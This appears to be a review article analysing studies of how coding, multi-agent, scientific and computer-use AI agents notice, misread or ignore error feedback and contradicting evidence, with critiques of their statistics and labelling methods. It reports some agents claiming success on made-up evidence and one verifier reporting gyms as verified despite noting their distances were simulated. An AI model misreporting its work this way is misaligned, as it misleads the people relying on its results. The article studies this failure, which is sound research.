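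In the run with the shared folder, Gemini 2.5 Pro overlooked evidence that part of its command had worked. After the first `sudo: not found`, it ran `mkdir -p /srv/shared && sudo groupadd research`. With `&&`, the shell runs the second part only if the first succeeds. The shell returned `sudo: not found` again, so the first part must have succeeded and the folder must have existed. The agent concluded instead that it lacked permission to create the folder. It moved to `/tmp`, where the same thing happened, and decided that it could not create folders there either. At step 4 it said it would continue without `sudo`, then issued a command containing `sudo` three times.

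Zhao and colleagues classify this run under "false premise", although "output misreading" would fit at least as well. If the annotators often chose "false premise" in such cases, the 4.4% for misreading is too low, and some of the 30.7% for false premises is neglected feedback.

### Does responding to errors explain success?

Visible error signals were about equally common in successful runs (74%) and failed ones (72%), so their frequency cannot explain why the response rate was 92% in successful runs and 37% in failed ones. Zhao and colleagues infer that recovery depends more on whether the agent acts on an error than on whether the error is visible. This is plausible, but comparing the two response rates is not fair.

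A successful run has no lock-in, so a response at any step counts. In a failed run, only responses before lock-in count, and half of these runs had locked in by about step 12. More steps bring more signals, and a single response is enough. If an agent responds to each signal independently with probability $q$, the chance that it responds to at least one of $n$ signals is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

With $q=0.37$, this is 37% for one signal and 90% for five. Two groups of agents that were equally attentive to each message could therefore produce nearly the whole gap if one group saw more messages in the period that counts.

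Late feedback probably also explains part of the gap, since the median first signal comes about four steps after the median lock-in. If the first signal came after lock-in in half the failed runs with a signal, the response rate in the other half would be 74%, much closer to the rate in successful runs. The definition of lock-in can also make a missed signal count as late, because when an agent overlooks an error and never recovers, the annotators can place lock-in before that error.

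Task difficulty is another possible explanation, because a hard task can produce errors that are difficult to interpret and is also more likely to end in failure. Studies of run length show that ignoring difficulty can be misleading. Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, compared three coding agents on two sets of real software bugs and found that failed runs were always longer on average, by between 13% and 82%. But a larger study by Mehtiyev and Assunção, which Zhao and colleagues cite, covered 9,374 runs and found that the link reversed after controlling for difficulty. No study has yet controlled for difficulty when measuring the gap in response rates.

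Agents also collect different feedback on harder tasks. The repair tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) have reference solutions that change an average of 107 lines across four files. In *From Plan to Action* (2026), Liu, Dehghan and colleagues ran the same agents on these tasks and on the easier SWE-Bench Verified. On the harder tasks, the agents gave up early on writing tests that reproduce the bug and relied more on the project's existing tests.

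An experiment by Liu and colleagues comes closer to showing cause and effect. They ran four models in the SWE-agent harness and varied its standard instructions, which tell the agent to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, edit the code and validate the fix. GPT-5 mini did much worse without the validation step, because it relied on that step to catch and revise wrong fixes before submitting. DeepSeek-V3 did only slightly worse, and Devstral-small was also less affected than GPT-5 mini.

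An agent that does about as well without test results as with them probably wasn't making much use of them. This explanation fits DeepSeek-V3, which often skipped validation when it had no plan to follow. It is less certain for Devstral-small, because agents sometimes ran the removed steps anyway, and Liu and colleagues suspect that this model had seen some of the fixes in training. Still, the GPT-5 mini result is better evidence that acting on feedback helps than the 92% and 37% figures, which probably have the direction of the effect right but overstate its size.

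### What agents do after lock-in

Only 18% of failing agents stopped soon after lock-in. Zhao and colleagues sorted the failed runs by what the agent did for most of the steps after lock-in. "Wasted steps" in the table is the total number of steps after lock-in across all failed runs.

| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
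| Stops quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Runs checks that cannot change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claims success on made-up evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Repairing the wrong problem accounts for the most wasted steps, but agents that do this have not entirely neglected their feedback. They notice that something is wrong and try to fix it, but misdiagnose the problem, so the feedback passes the "noticed" link and fails at "understood". More error messages may not help such an agent, since each one can prompt another repair of the wrong part.

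Repetition is the clearest case of neglect in the table, because the agent keeps getting the same bad result and does not change its approach. Repeating agents wasted more steps on average than agents whose repairs followed a wrong diagnosis, even though their median was lower. The share of wasted steps divided by the share of runs is 1.9 for repetition and 1.6 for wrong repairs. A few very long loops would explain the higher average.

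Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, and failed attempts took 12. Zhao and colleagues suggest limiting how long an agent may spend on a repair. A limit would save steps, but it would also cut off some slow recoveries that would have succeeded, and the medians do not show how many. It is also hard to tell during a run that lock-in has passed, since a separate model that read unfinished runs flagged fewer than 9% of failures before that point.

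Majgaonkar and colleagues describe a case in which a wrong diagnosis survived repeated errors. The task was to fix a faulty polynomial calculation in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. One agent, Prometheus, decided that the fault lay in how the code handled symbols. When it tested its change, it got recursion errors, which occur when a function keeps calling itself. It added code to handle them and reasoned about the error over several rounds, but never reconsidered where the original fault was. Another agent, OpenHands, began with the same idea and wrote patches for a series of increasingly unrelated error messages. Both agents responded to nearly every message but did not consider what the messages had in common.

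### Failing tests

An agent that sees a test fail and submits its work anyway would clearly be neglecting feedback. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come close to counting such cases. They ran three sizes of Nvidia's open model Nemotron-3, along with Mistral Medium 3.5, on the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench Verified. For each unsolved task, GPT-5.5 identified the earliest stage where the agent went wrong: finding the file, finding the lines, writing the fix or verifying it.

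Verification was the earliest failed stage in 0.9% to 12.3% of unsolved tasks, or about 4 to 20 of the 500 runs, depending on the model and harness settings. This category covers agents that never ran the tests, agents that misread the result and agents that submitted a change that breaks other tests. So the share of agents that saw a failure and submitted anyway could be well below these figures.

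The true number could also be higher, because the researchers recorded only the earliest mistake in each run. If an agent writes a wrong fix, sees the tests fail and submits the fix anyway, the run counts as a failure to write the fix. With the full set of tools, more than half of Mistral's unsolved tasks were counted this way, and any of them might include an ignored test. The count is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how often agents disregard failing tests.

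The same experiments suggest that running more tests does not help much by itself. When the largest Nemotron-3 model had to keep a written plan, its median run shrank from 108 turns to 74, mostly because it checked less after its edits. Its success rate went from 67.8% to 65.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Either most of the extra checks confirmed fixes that were already right, or the model did not change much in response to the results.

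Many agents have no test result to respond to. *RepoLaunch* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined failed repairs in seven programming languages. When agents failed to reproduce a bug or validate a fix, it was mostly because they did not know how to run the project's code. Some agents do not try to run it. Liu and colleagues show an example in which an agent reads the code, edits it and submits without running anything.

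Following a failing test can also be a mistake, because the test itself may be wrong. In the study by Liu and colleagues, each of the four models solved between 11 and 34 tasks without the standard instructions that it had failed with them. Much of this was chance, and the difference persisted in only 4 to 16 tasks per model when the researchers repeated the runs. In these tasks, the instructions had led the agent to write a faulty test to reproduce the bug, and it kept changing its code to pass that test. Without the instructions, it skipped the test and wrote a correct fix, possibly from memory of the published one.

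Liu and colleagues also report a model that persistently failed to act on errors, although these errors concerned the tool format rather than tests. When they removed the reproduction step from the instructions, DeepSeek-R1 wrote its tool calls as plain text in 349 of 497 tasks, which caused repeated errors until the harness ended the run. Adding a request for a summary at the end had the same effect in 413 tasks. The model was able to use the format, since it solved far more tasks under the standard instructions. Small changes to the instructions seem to have caused a failure that error messages could not correct.

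### Whether failure categories include neglect

Studies that sort failures into categories can report neglected feedback only if they have a category for it, and most of these studies don't. *SWE-Compass* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) sorted 600 failed runs from each of three models into six categories, plus one for rare cases. Li and colleagues used eleven categories.

| Study | Separate category for ignored feedback | Nearest categories |
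|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | yes, "ignored signal" (4.1%) | output misreading (4.4%) |
| Li and colleagues | no | loops of edits and errors (under 4%); submitting prematurely |
| Fan and colleagues | no | verification (0.9–12.3%) |
| Xu and colleagues, *SWE-Compass* | no | infinite loop (8.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro); inadequate testing (20.8% for Claude Sonnet 4) |

The closest failure categories in *SWE-Compass* are poor measures of how often agents ignore feedback. "Inadequate testing" means that the agent's tests missed something, such as an unusual input, so it describes feedback that the agent failed to obtain. "Infinite loop" includes repeated attempts at one solution, but also endless reading of files, which need not involve any error. An agent that ignores an error once and then submits a wrong fix would probably be classed as having misunderstood the task or delivered an incomplete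 solution, two categories that together cover more than 60% of failures.

The choice of categories also affects results that look comparable. Gaps in technical knowledge account for 5% to 8% of failures in *SWE-Compass* and 24% in the terminal runs. The two studies used different tasks, but they also classified failures differently. Zhao and colleagues looked for what triggered the decisive error, whereas *SWE-Compass* has broad categories for misunderstood requirements and incomplete fixes, which can include failures caused by a lack of knowledge. The *SWE-Compass* labels also came from Claude Sonnet 4, one of the three models under study. The absence of neglect from most of these lists is therefore weak evidence of how common it is.

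### Fewer loops of edits and errors

One failure that does involve ignored errors, the edit-error loop, has become much rarer. In this loop, the agent makes one edit after another and gets an error each time. Li and colleagues report that the 2024 paper that introduced SWE-agent attributed 23.4% of GPT-4's failures to such loops. In their own runs with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, the share was under 4%.

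These percentages are shares of failed runs, and the failure rate has changed too. Deng and colleagues note that SWE-agent solved 12.5% of the original SWE-bench in 2024, so 23.4% of failures would be about a fifth of all runs. In the newer experiments, every combination of model and harness solved at least 18% of the Linux tasks, so the loops occurred in at most roughly 3% of all runs. The improvement looks just as large when measured as a share of all runs.

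The comparison is imperfect because the two papers use different tasks and categories, and GPT-5.2 assigned most of the newer labels. Li and colleagues say the proportions from GPT-5.2's labels differed from those of human labellers by no more than 20%. If they mean 20% of each figure, 4% might really be 5%, which hardly matters, but if they mean 20 percentage points, the possible error is larger than the whole category.

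Better harnesses may partly explain why long loops have become less common. The harness that Fan and colleagues built checks every edited Python file for basic errors and adds the findings to the tool's reply. It also sends a reminder after five identical tool calls in a row and ends the run after eight identical failing ones. A harness like this would reduce the number of long loops even if the model had not improved.

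Results on setting up software also suggest that the models have improved. RepoLaunch is an agent that installs and compiles unfamiliar projects, which produces many explicit errors. It succeeded on 78.9% of 152 project versions with GPT-5, 84.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 90.8% with Claude Sonnet 5. On the Python projects, RepoLaunch with GPT-5 succeeded on 78.6%, compared with 40.5% and 23.8% for two tools that follow fixed rules and cannot react to errors. Some of this advantage comes from reading documentation and searching the web, but Li and colleagues attribute most of it to the agents' ability to revise their commands after an error.

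Both improvements concern errors that the computer reports immediately. In the terminal runs, the most common cause of failure was a false assumption, which may not produce an error message for many steps. The models in those runs date from 2025, so it is unclear whether the leading models of late 2026 make fewer such assumptions or abandon them sooner when an error appears.

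## Why agents keep beliefs that the evidence contradicts

False assumptions were the most common cause of failure in the terminal runs, and agents held on to some of them through many error messages. An agent can respond to every message and try something new each time without ever questioning the assumption behind the errors. Wang and colleagues looked for this in 95 failed runs by recording where the fault behind each failure entered, whether anything in the run contradicted it, and how the agents responded.

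### What happened to the contrary evidence

The runs come from two public collections of failures by multi-agent systems, in which several agents divide up a task and message each other. Twenty-nine runs used Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs a web surfer, a file reader, a coder and a terminal agent. Another 59 used CaptainAgent, in which a manager assembles a team of agents with expert roles. The other seven came from a mix of systems. Both collections date from 2025, so no run involves a model from 2026.

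For each run, the annotator identified the earliest fault that led to the final failure. In 40 runs, an agent made a wrong decision despite having adequate information. In 25, an agent fabricated something, such as a fact it hadn't looked up, and in 10, an agent misread or dropped an observation. The annotator then searched each run for anything before the failure that contradicted the faulty belief or action.

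Of the 95 runs, 68 contained such evidence. In 41 of these, the evidence was in an agent's input, but no agent mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and continued unchanged. Agents acted on it in only 7. In the one remaining run, presumably no agent saw the evidence, since that was the only other category.

An agent can notice something without writing about it, so the 41 silent cases are not necessarily failures to notice, though they look like it. The 19 acknowledged cases are clearer. In one, a verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated", meaning that nobody had measured them or looked them up, and still reported the gyms as verified. The agent had noticed the evidence and probably understood it, but did not change its result.

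In 32 of the 68 runs, the agent adopted a belief that its own records already contradicted, rather than being slow to give up an earlier one. In the terminal runs, the first visible sign of the decisive error usually came well after it, but Zhao and colleagues looked for signs of an error that had already happened, so they would not have counted earlier evidence.

Contrary evidence was more common in Magentic-One's runs (90%) than in CaptainAgent's (64%), probably partly because Magentic-One's runs are several times longer and so contain more observations.

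### New plans that keep the old belief

In 29 of the 95 runs, an agent or tool flagged that the work had gone off course. The agent that made the mistake or its orchestrator did so in 17 runs, a tool or verifier in 9, and another agent in 3. In 14 more runs, an agent only expressed doubt, with a phrase such as "please verify", and nobody followed up.

Agents responded in 34 runs, usually with a new plan or another attempt. At least five of these responses came without a flag, perhaps because an agent can retry a failed step without saying that anything is wrong. No response fully removed the false belief or whatever else the fault had corrupted, and only four removed part of it.

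Magentic-One's orchestrator keeps a ledger of its team's progress. It often noted there that the team was going in circles, and then wrote a new plan. The new plan typically told an agent to try something else but still relied on the mistaken belief behind the loop, so the team ended up in a similar loop. Suppose a team wrongly believes that a museum's website gives the date of an exhibition. After several failed searches of the site, the orchestrator flags a loop and tells the web-surfing agent to go through the site's menus instead. This will also fail, because the date isn't on the site.

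Agents keep beliefs that the evidence contradicts partly because a wrong assumption in a plan or a list of established facts stays in their input. In a multi-agent system, other agents receive it too. In 74 of the 95 runs, agents kept and reused the faulty material. An agent that replans from the same list of facts is unlikely to reach a different conclusion.

The method nearly guaranteed the finding that no response worked. The annotator picked a fault whose consequences reached the final failure, so a fault that the agents had fully repaired could not qualify. The agents did repair some errors. In 11 of the 88 Magentic-One and CaptainAgent runs, the annotator placed the fault later than the step that human labellers had marked as decisive, mostly because the agents had later repaired the error at that step. The study therefore describes unsuccessful replanning but cannot measure how often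 replanning fails.

The results also call for caution because Claude did all the annotation, with a separate instance reading each run, and Wang and colleagues have no human annotations of the same fields to compare with. Claude rated its own confidence as high for only 38 records. In 59% of the runs where people had marked a step, Claude placed the original fault within one step of it, although the two labels don't mean quite the same thing. Contrary evidence is also easier to spot when the reader knows the run failed.

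The sample was not random either. The researchers annotated 96 of 203 runs in batches until their budget ran out, then excluded one with a correct answer. For the two main systems, the annotated runs were about as long as those in the full collection. A bigger problem is that all 95 remaining runs failed. Successful runs may contain just as much unused evidence, in which case ignoring evidence would explain little about why runs fail.

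### Agents in the laboratory

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) covers scientific agents' successes as well as their failures. It reports more than 25,000 runs in eight domains, mostly in chemistry and materials science. In some tasks, the agent carries out a known procedure, such as a molecular simulation. In others, it must form and test hypotheses, for example to identify the metal ions in a solution by adding reagents and observing which solids form.

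The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b, each run in two harnesses. One harness followed the ReAct pattern, in which the model writes out its reasoning between actions. In the other, the model requested tools through the provider's built-in format and did not have to explain what it was doing.

To see how agents treated evidence, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the models under study, label the steps of a sample of runs as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or commitments. They then linked related steps, for instance when a result contradicted a hypothesis. The sample covered 619 tasks, according to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* On 25 runs that human experts also labelled, Claude's labels matched theirs 95.7% of the time.

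| Pattern | Share of labelled runs |
|---|---|
| The agent obtained a result and went on without using it | 68% |
| It stated a hypothesis and designed no test for it | 53% |
| It never updated a belief | 71% |
| It revised a belief because evidence refuted it | 26% |
| It used several independent tests on one hypothesis | 7% |

In one run, the agent had to work out the structure of an unknown molecule from its spectra, and it proposed an isopropyl ester. An isopropyl group has six equivalent hydrogen atoms, so the predicted spectrum had a signal for six hydrogens at position 1.46. The measured spectrum had a signal nearby, at 1.43, but for only three hydrogens. The agent noted the discrepancy and submitted the isopropyl ester anyway.

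Another agent was setting up a simulation and mistook a folder for the file that describes the forces between atoms. When the program reported "lost atoms", the agent blamed the heating rate. It ran into three errors and revised none of its six hypotheses.

The 68% is the share of runs in which the agent left at least one result unused, and not every unused result matters. The rate was highest for tasks with known procedures (82%) and lowest for tasks that depend on hypotheses (60%). Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that agents do not adapt their reasoning to the task, but this difference suggests otherwise. Either agents pay somewhat more attention to evidence when the task depends on it, or the agent could safely skip many of the unused results in the procedural tasks.

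The 26% is a share of all labelled runs, including any in which no evidence refuted the agent's hypotheses, for example because its first guess was correct. Agents therefore probably revise a belief more than 26% of the time once the evidence has refuted it, though the published rates do not show how much more. N.M. Anoop Krishnan, one of the researchers, told Science News that an agent won't change its hypothesis or plan even when the evidence against it is clear. That is too strong for these data, since agents did make such a change in about a quarter of the runs.

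The labels also depend on what agents write. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a research agent that planned its work, tested hypotheses, gathered evidence, and then moved on to further hypotheses or tests without ever writing down a belief and updating it. The evidence may still have influenced which hypothesis came next. When the harness made the agent record its beliefs and tie each change to a piece of evidence, its final verdicts depended more on the evidence it had collected than on its initial guesses.

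That result complicates the claim by Ríos-García and colleagues that the problem lies in the model and that better harnesses cannot fix it. Their main statistic is that the model's reasoning ability accounts for 41.4% of the explained variation in task success and the harness for 1.5%. But this statistic measures success rather than the use of evidence, and the rates in the table come only from ReAct runs, so they cannot show whether the harness matters. Experts labelled another 773 runs by hand and found that most behaviours differed more between models than between harnesses, but both harnesses were simple and neither required the agent to keep track of its beliefs.

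Another experiment supports their view better. The researchers started agents off with steps from an earlier successful run, including its reasoning and results. For procedural tasks, one or two steps were enough to raise the success rate. When identifying ions, working out molecular structures and planning chemical syntheses, agents improved only if they received nearly the whole run, so a good start did not lead them to reason well for the rest of the task.

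### How much a contradiction should count

Keeping a belief after one contrary result can be reasonable. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a hypothesis $H$ is true after evidence $E$:

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\neg H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \neg H)}.$$

Suppose an agent is 99% sure that a file path is right, or odds of 99 to 1. It then gets an error that is ten times as likely if the path is wrong as if it is right. The odds fall to 9.9 to 1, so the agent should still be about 91% sure, and it makes sense to look for another cause first. A second, independent error of the same strength brings the odds to about even, and a third makes them about 10 to 1 against the path.

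An agent that explains away each error separately never gets that far. If its odds return to 99 to 1 every time, no single error takes them below 9.9 to 1, and it can meet any number of errors without changing its mind. This could explain the simulation run with three errors and no revised hypothesis, and the SymPy repair in which an agent fixed one recursion error after another. However, none of these studies measured an agent's confidence after each error.

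The arithmetic also shows a weakness in the count by Wang and colleagues, whose protocol records whether evidence contradicted a belief but not how strongly. In some of the 60 runs where agents ignored or merely acknowledged the evidence, that evidence may have been weak.

### When the feedback is known to be right

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models feedback from a source with access to the correct answer, which removes most of the doubt about the evidence. It tested three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the latter with and without extended thinking. The models answered questions without tools, so they were not agents, but the setup isolates the step from understanding a correction to using it.

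The model first attempts a problem. If its answer is wrong, a second model, GPT-4.1 mini, receives the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full solution. GPT-4.1 mini explains the mistake without revealing the answer, and a filter masks the answer if it appears in the feedback. The first model then tries again with all its earlier attempts and the feedback in its prompt. This repeats for up to ten rounds.

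Accuracy usually rose quickly for two to four rounds of feedback and then levelled off below the target, which is the accuracy a model would reach if it used all the valid feedback. Even the best models ended 15–25% below the target on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and 3–8% below it on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Jiang and colleagues call this shortfall feedback friction.

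The models did use much of the feedback. Llama 4 Maverick's final accuracy on AIME rose by 27 percentage points, to 73.3%, when it got explanations instead of just being told that it was wrong. On GPQA it reached 96.5%. Friction concerns the few problems that remain after these gains. OpenAI's o4-mini classified the problems that Claude 3.7 still had wrong after ten rounds, and on the four benchmarks reported, it attributed 63% to 100% of them to a failure to use clear and accurate feedback. Some of these percentages may be based on very few problems, since AIME 2024 has only 30 in total and one of the GPQA results, 85.7% against 14.3%, matches a split of six problems to one.

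Models probably fail to act on some feedback because they lack the skill. A model can accept that its third step is wrong and still be unable to do the step correctly. In one task, the models had to multiply five-digit numbers using the rules of base 16, and none exceeded 20% accuracy even after ten rounds of feedback.

Multiple-choice questions give better evidence of neglect, because a model can use the feedback without knowing the subject. If a question has four options, a model that crosses off each rejected option must be right by its fourth attempt. The models often returned to the same one or two options over several rounds, even after being told these were wrong.

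Jiang and colleagues could not explain why models got stuck on wrong answers. A model's confidence in its first answer, measured by the average probability of the words it produced, did not predict whether it would improve. Familiar subjects and longer chains of reasoning did not explain the problem either, and different models got stuck on different questions. One possible explanation that remains is self-conditioning, in which a model tends to repeat its earlier wrong answers because every new attempt has them in its input. Making the output more random helped little. Generating 25 answers and discarding those already rejected helped more. This is consistent with self-conditioning, but discarding wrong answers would also help a model that was merely guessing.

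More recently, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reported more encouraging results. It compared how well a large and a small model improved flawed responses with and without feedback. On naturally occurring responses, feedback raised the share of resolved issues from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one. Feedback therefore eliminated about 63% of the failures that remained without it for the large model and about 36% for the small one, so by this measure the stronger model made better use of it. On responses that the researchers had corrupted themselves, the figures were 68% and 61%. The paper concludes that small models benefit far more, which is true in percentage points, but the large model had fewer issues left to fix.

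### Feedback after every step

If agents go wrong because their beliefs gradually stop matching the facts, showing them the true state after every action should help. *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation* (Göbel, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 102 Blocksworld problems, which require rearranging stacks of blocks one block at a time. In one condition, the model wrote a complete plan and, if it was invalid, started again from scratch without learning what had gone wrong. In the other, it made one move at a time in a simulator, which returned the new arrangement and reported whether the model had reached the goal. The model could also reset the blocks and start over. Both conditions had a limit of 180 seconds per problem.

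In tests by Göbel and colleagues, the model solved 65 problems (63.7%) when it wrote whole plans and 68 (66.7%) when it received feedback after each move. With feedback, it used 5.7 times as many tokens per solved problem. They ran each condition once per problem, so a difference of three could easily be chance.

The feedback condition faced a demanding comparison, because the model that wrote whole plans had many attempts. That model needed a median of two attempts on the problems it solved and made 15 on those it failed, and an outside check determined when it stopped. The result therefore shows that step-by-step feedback was barely better than repeated fresh starts within the same time. A fresh start has the advantage of discarding whatever false belief spoiled the last attempt.

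On six problems, the agent with feedback decided that no solution existed and gave up. In the other condition, the model found a valid plan for four of them. The simulator's replies could not have corrected this mistake directly, because they showed where the blocks were but not whether the agent was getting closer to a solution. Göbel and colleagues think this is why feedback helps coding agents more. A compiler error or a failed test shows that something is wrong, whereas the planning agent had to judge its own progress. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test a version with a progress signal. They also suspect that the model partly recalled solutions from training data, which would leave less for feedback to improve.

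Agents may also fail to ask for feedback. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) tested four models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, on 50 planning tasks in two forms. In the offline form, the model wrote a complete plan. In the online form, it acted through tools that returned only an acknowledgement after each action, so it had to request the current state to see it. An action that was impossible in the current state ended the run.

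The best offline configuration solved 78% of the solvable tasks, and no online agent solved more than 40%. This is odd because an online agent can always do what an offline planner does. It can read the task in four calls, carry out a plan of $L$ steps and submit, which takes $L+5$ calls, or $2L+5$ if it checks the state before every step. The limit was 20 calls or three times the length of the shortest plan, whichever was greater, so on a task with a shortest plan of ten steps, an agent had 30 calls and needed only 25 even if it checked every step. The tools and the limit therefore cannot explain the drop. Agents acted far more often than they checked the state, and most failed runs ended with an impossible action.

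Ten of the tasks had no solution, and the models recognised this in fewer than 10% of attempts. They almost never declared a solvable task impossible, although Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in Blocksworld. Recognising an impossible task is harder than reacting to an error message, because no single observation contradicts the belief that a solution exists. The agent has to infer that there is none from everything it has seen.

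### Models from late 2026

Evidence on the newest models is indirect. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects, which they grade by the standards they apply to people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October 2026, each averaging 65%. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested newer versions of both and four other models, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

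A model can fall short of that standard for many reasons, and neither result shows what the models did when evidence contradicted their beliefs. The newest model Ríos-García and colleagues studied was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the runs Wang and colleagues examined are no more recent. The rates in both studies may not hold for models released a year later.

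## How often web and desktop agents repair their own errors

Agents repaired 52% of the errors that Duan and colleagues counted across successful and failed runs. The rate varied widely between models and between kinds of task.

### How they marked an error and its repair

The 1,259 runs come from two public collections. In 986 of them, agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2.5 used a mouse and keyboard to do tasks in desktop and browser applications from the OSWorld-Verified benchmark. In the other 273, GPT-5 did tasks on websites using the SeeAct harness. Two language models drafted labels for every run, and three researchers checked them. The checked labels cover 1,403 errors made by the agents.

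Each error has up to three marked steps. Onset is the step where the error first appears. Recognition is the earliest step at which the agent acknowledges the error or clearly tries to correct it. Recovery is the earliest step at which the environment shows that the error, or the obstacle it created, is gone. In one run, an agent looking for a flight on Delta's website selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field at step 3 and typed "SEA" there at step 4. It recognised the problem at step 5 and reopened Delta's site at step 8 to resume the search.

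An agent can also recover from an error without visibly recognizing it. Duan and colleagues give the example of a shopping agent that has already established that one product is over budget and another meets every requirement. It keeps switching between the two pages without learning anything new, then chooses the right product. The switching was an error, and the agent stopped without visibly diagnosing it at any step.

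### How many errors the agents repaired

Agents repaired 54.8% of their errors on desktop tasks (659 of 1,202) and 32.8% on web tasks (66 of 201). The per-run figures in the table are calculated from the published counts.

| Agent | Runs | Errors per run | Errors repaired | Unrepaired errors per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, desktop | 304 | 1.93 | 45.6% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, desktop | 339 | 1.01 | 65.9% | 0.35 |
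| Kimi K2.5, desktop | 343 | 0.79 | 60.9% | 0.31 |
| GPT-5, web | 273 | 0.74 | 32.8% | 0.49 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 made about half as many errors per run as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and repaired a larger share of them, so it left a third as many unrepaired. Kimi K2.5 repaired a smaller share than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but made fewer errors, so it left slightly fewer unrepaired. The repair rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how many errors an agent leaves unrepaired.

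The models did not all make errors on the same tasks, which could distort the comparison. On tasks where all three desktop models made errors, the repair rates were 43.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 64.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 52.7% for Kimi K2.5. The gap between the two Claude models hardly changed. Kimi's rate was eight points lower than its overall rate, probably because errors on easier tasks had raised the overall rate.

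The models also succeeded on different tasks. Duan and colleagues found that, of the shared tasks on which at least one model repaired all its errors, all three models did so on only 7.8% and exactly one did so on 52.9%. The overlap should be larger if task difficulty alone determined success. Some of the variation is probably chance, since each model attempted each task only once.

The gap between desktop and web tasks is harder to interpret, because the model and the harness differ too. The web records also contain no screenshots, so the annotators could confirm a repair only from the feedback on each action and some details of the selected page element, and would have missed any repair visible only on the page. Some evidence suggests that missing screenshots affect such judgments. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) had two language models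 judge 150 runs that benchmarks had scored as failures. Without screenshots, one model changed its verdict on 12 runs and the other on 13, and both found fewer runs in which the agent had actually succeeded. The true repair rate for web tasks may therefore be higher than 32.8%.

When agents repaired an error, the median repair took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks. The slowest took 78 steps on desktop tasks and 48 on web tasks. Agents typically recognised an error about one step after it began, while the time from recognition to repair varied more. Of the desktop errors that agents recognised and repaired, 73.3% were fixed within two steps of recognition. A person who steps in at the first sign of trouble will often interrupt a repair that was about to happen, so Duan and colleagues also tried to predict which errors need intervention.

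A newer model does not necessarily repair a larger share of its errors. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) covers 3,718 runs by eleven models on 169 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate, 63.9%, but the lowest reported score for recovering from mistakes. This may be because a strong model avoids the easy mistakes, so its recovery score depends on a few hard ones.

### Why repairing only some errors did not help

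Duan and colleagues also compared task completion across 727 runs with at least one error. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they repaired every error, 18.0% when they repaired some and 20.6% when they repaired none.

The likely reason is that one remaining error can be enough to fail a task. Suppose an agent would complete a task with probability $c$ if no errors remained, and each remaining error independently blocks the task with probability $b$. With $u$ unrepaired errors, the chance of completing the task is

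$$c(1-b)^u.$$

This formula does not include the number of repaired errors. If $c$ is 0.60 and a run with one remaining error succeeds about 20% of the time, $b$ is about two thirds. On this model, an agent that makes five errors and repairs four succeeds no more often than one that makes a single error and does not repair it.

The comparison may still understate the value of partial repair. A partly repaired run must contain at least two errors, while a run with no repairs may contain only one. Runs with more errors probably involve harder tasks, which would lower their completion rate whatever the agent repaired. Comparing runs with the same number of errors would reduce this problem, but Duan and colleagues do not report that comparison.

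Of the runs in which the agent repaired every error, 40% still failed. The annotators may have missed an error in some of them, and the benchmark may have scored others wrongly. Dong and colleagues found that OSWorld's automatic checker had rejected a valid solution in 8 of 57 runs it scored as failures.

### An unrepaired error is not always neglected feedback

Agents left 678 of the 1,403 errors (48%) unrepaired, but this figure does not measure how often they neglected feedback. An agent may have noticed an error and tried several fixes without success, or it may have run out of steps. It may also have misread the task and never received feedback that contradicted its reading.

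Knowing how often agents recognised the errors they failed to repair would help, but Duan and colleagues break down recognition only for the repaired ones:

| | Visible recognition | No visible recognition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired | 553 | 172 | 725 |
| Not repaired | not reported | not reported | 678 |

Even a complete table would not give a rate of neglect, because an agent can acknowledge a problem and carry on as before, as some did in the runs Wang and colleagues examined. Measuring neglect would require recording what the agent did after it received contrary feedback. Some repaired errors would also count, since an agent that took 78 steps to fix a mistake may have ignored feedback during many of them.

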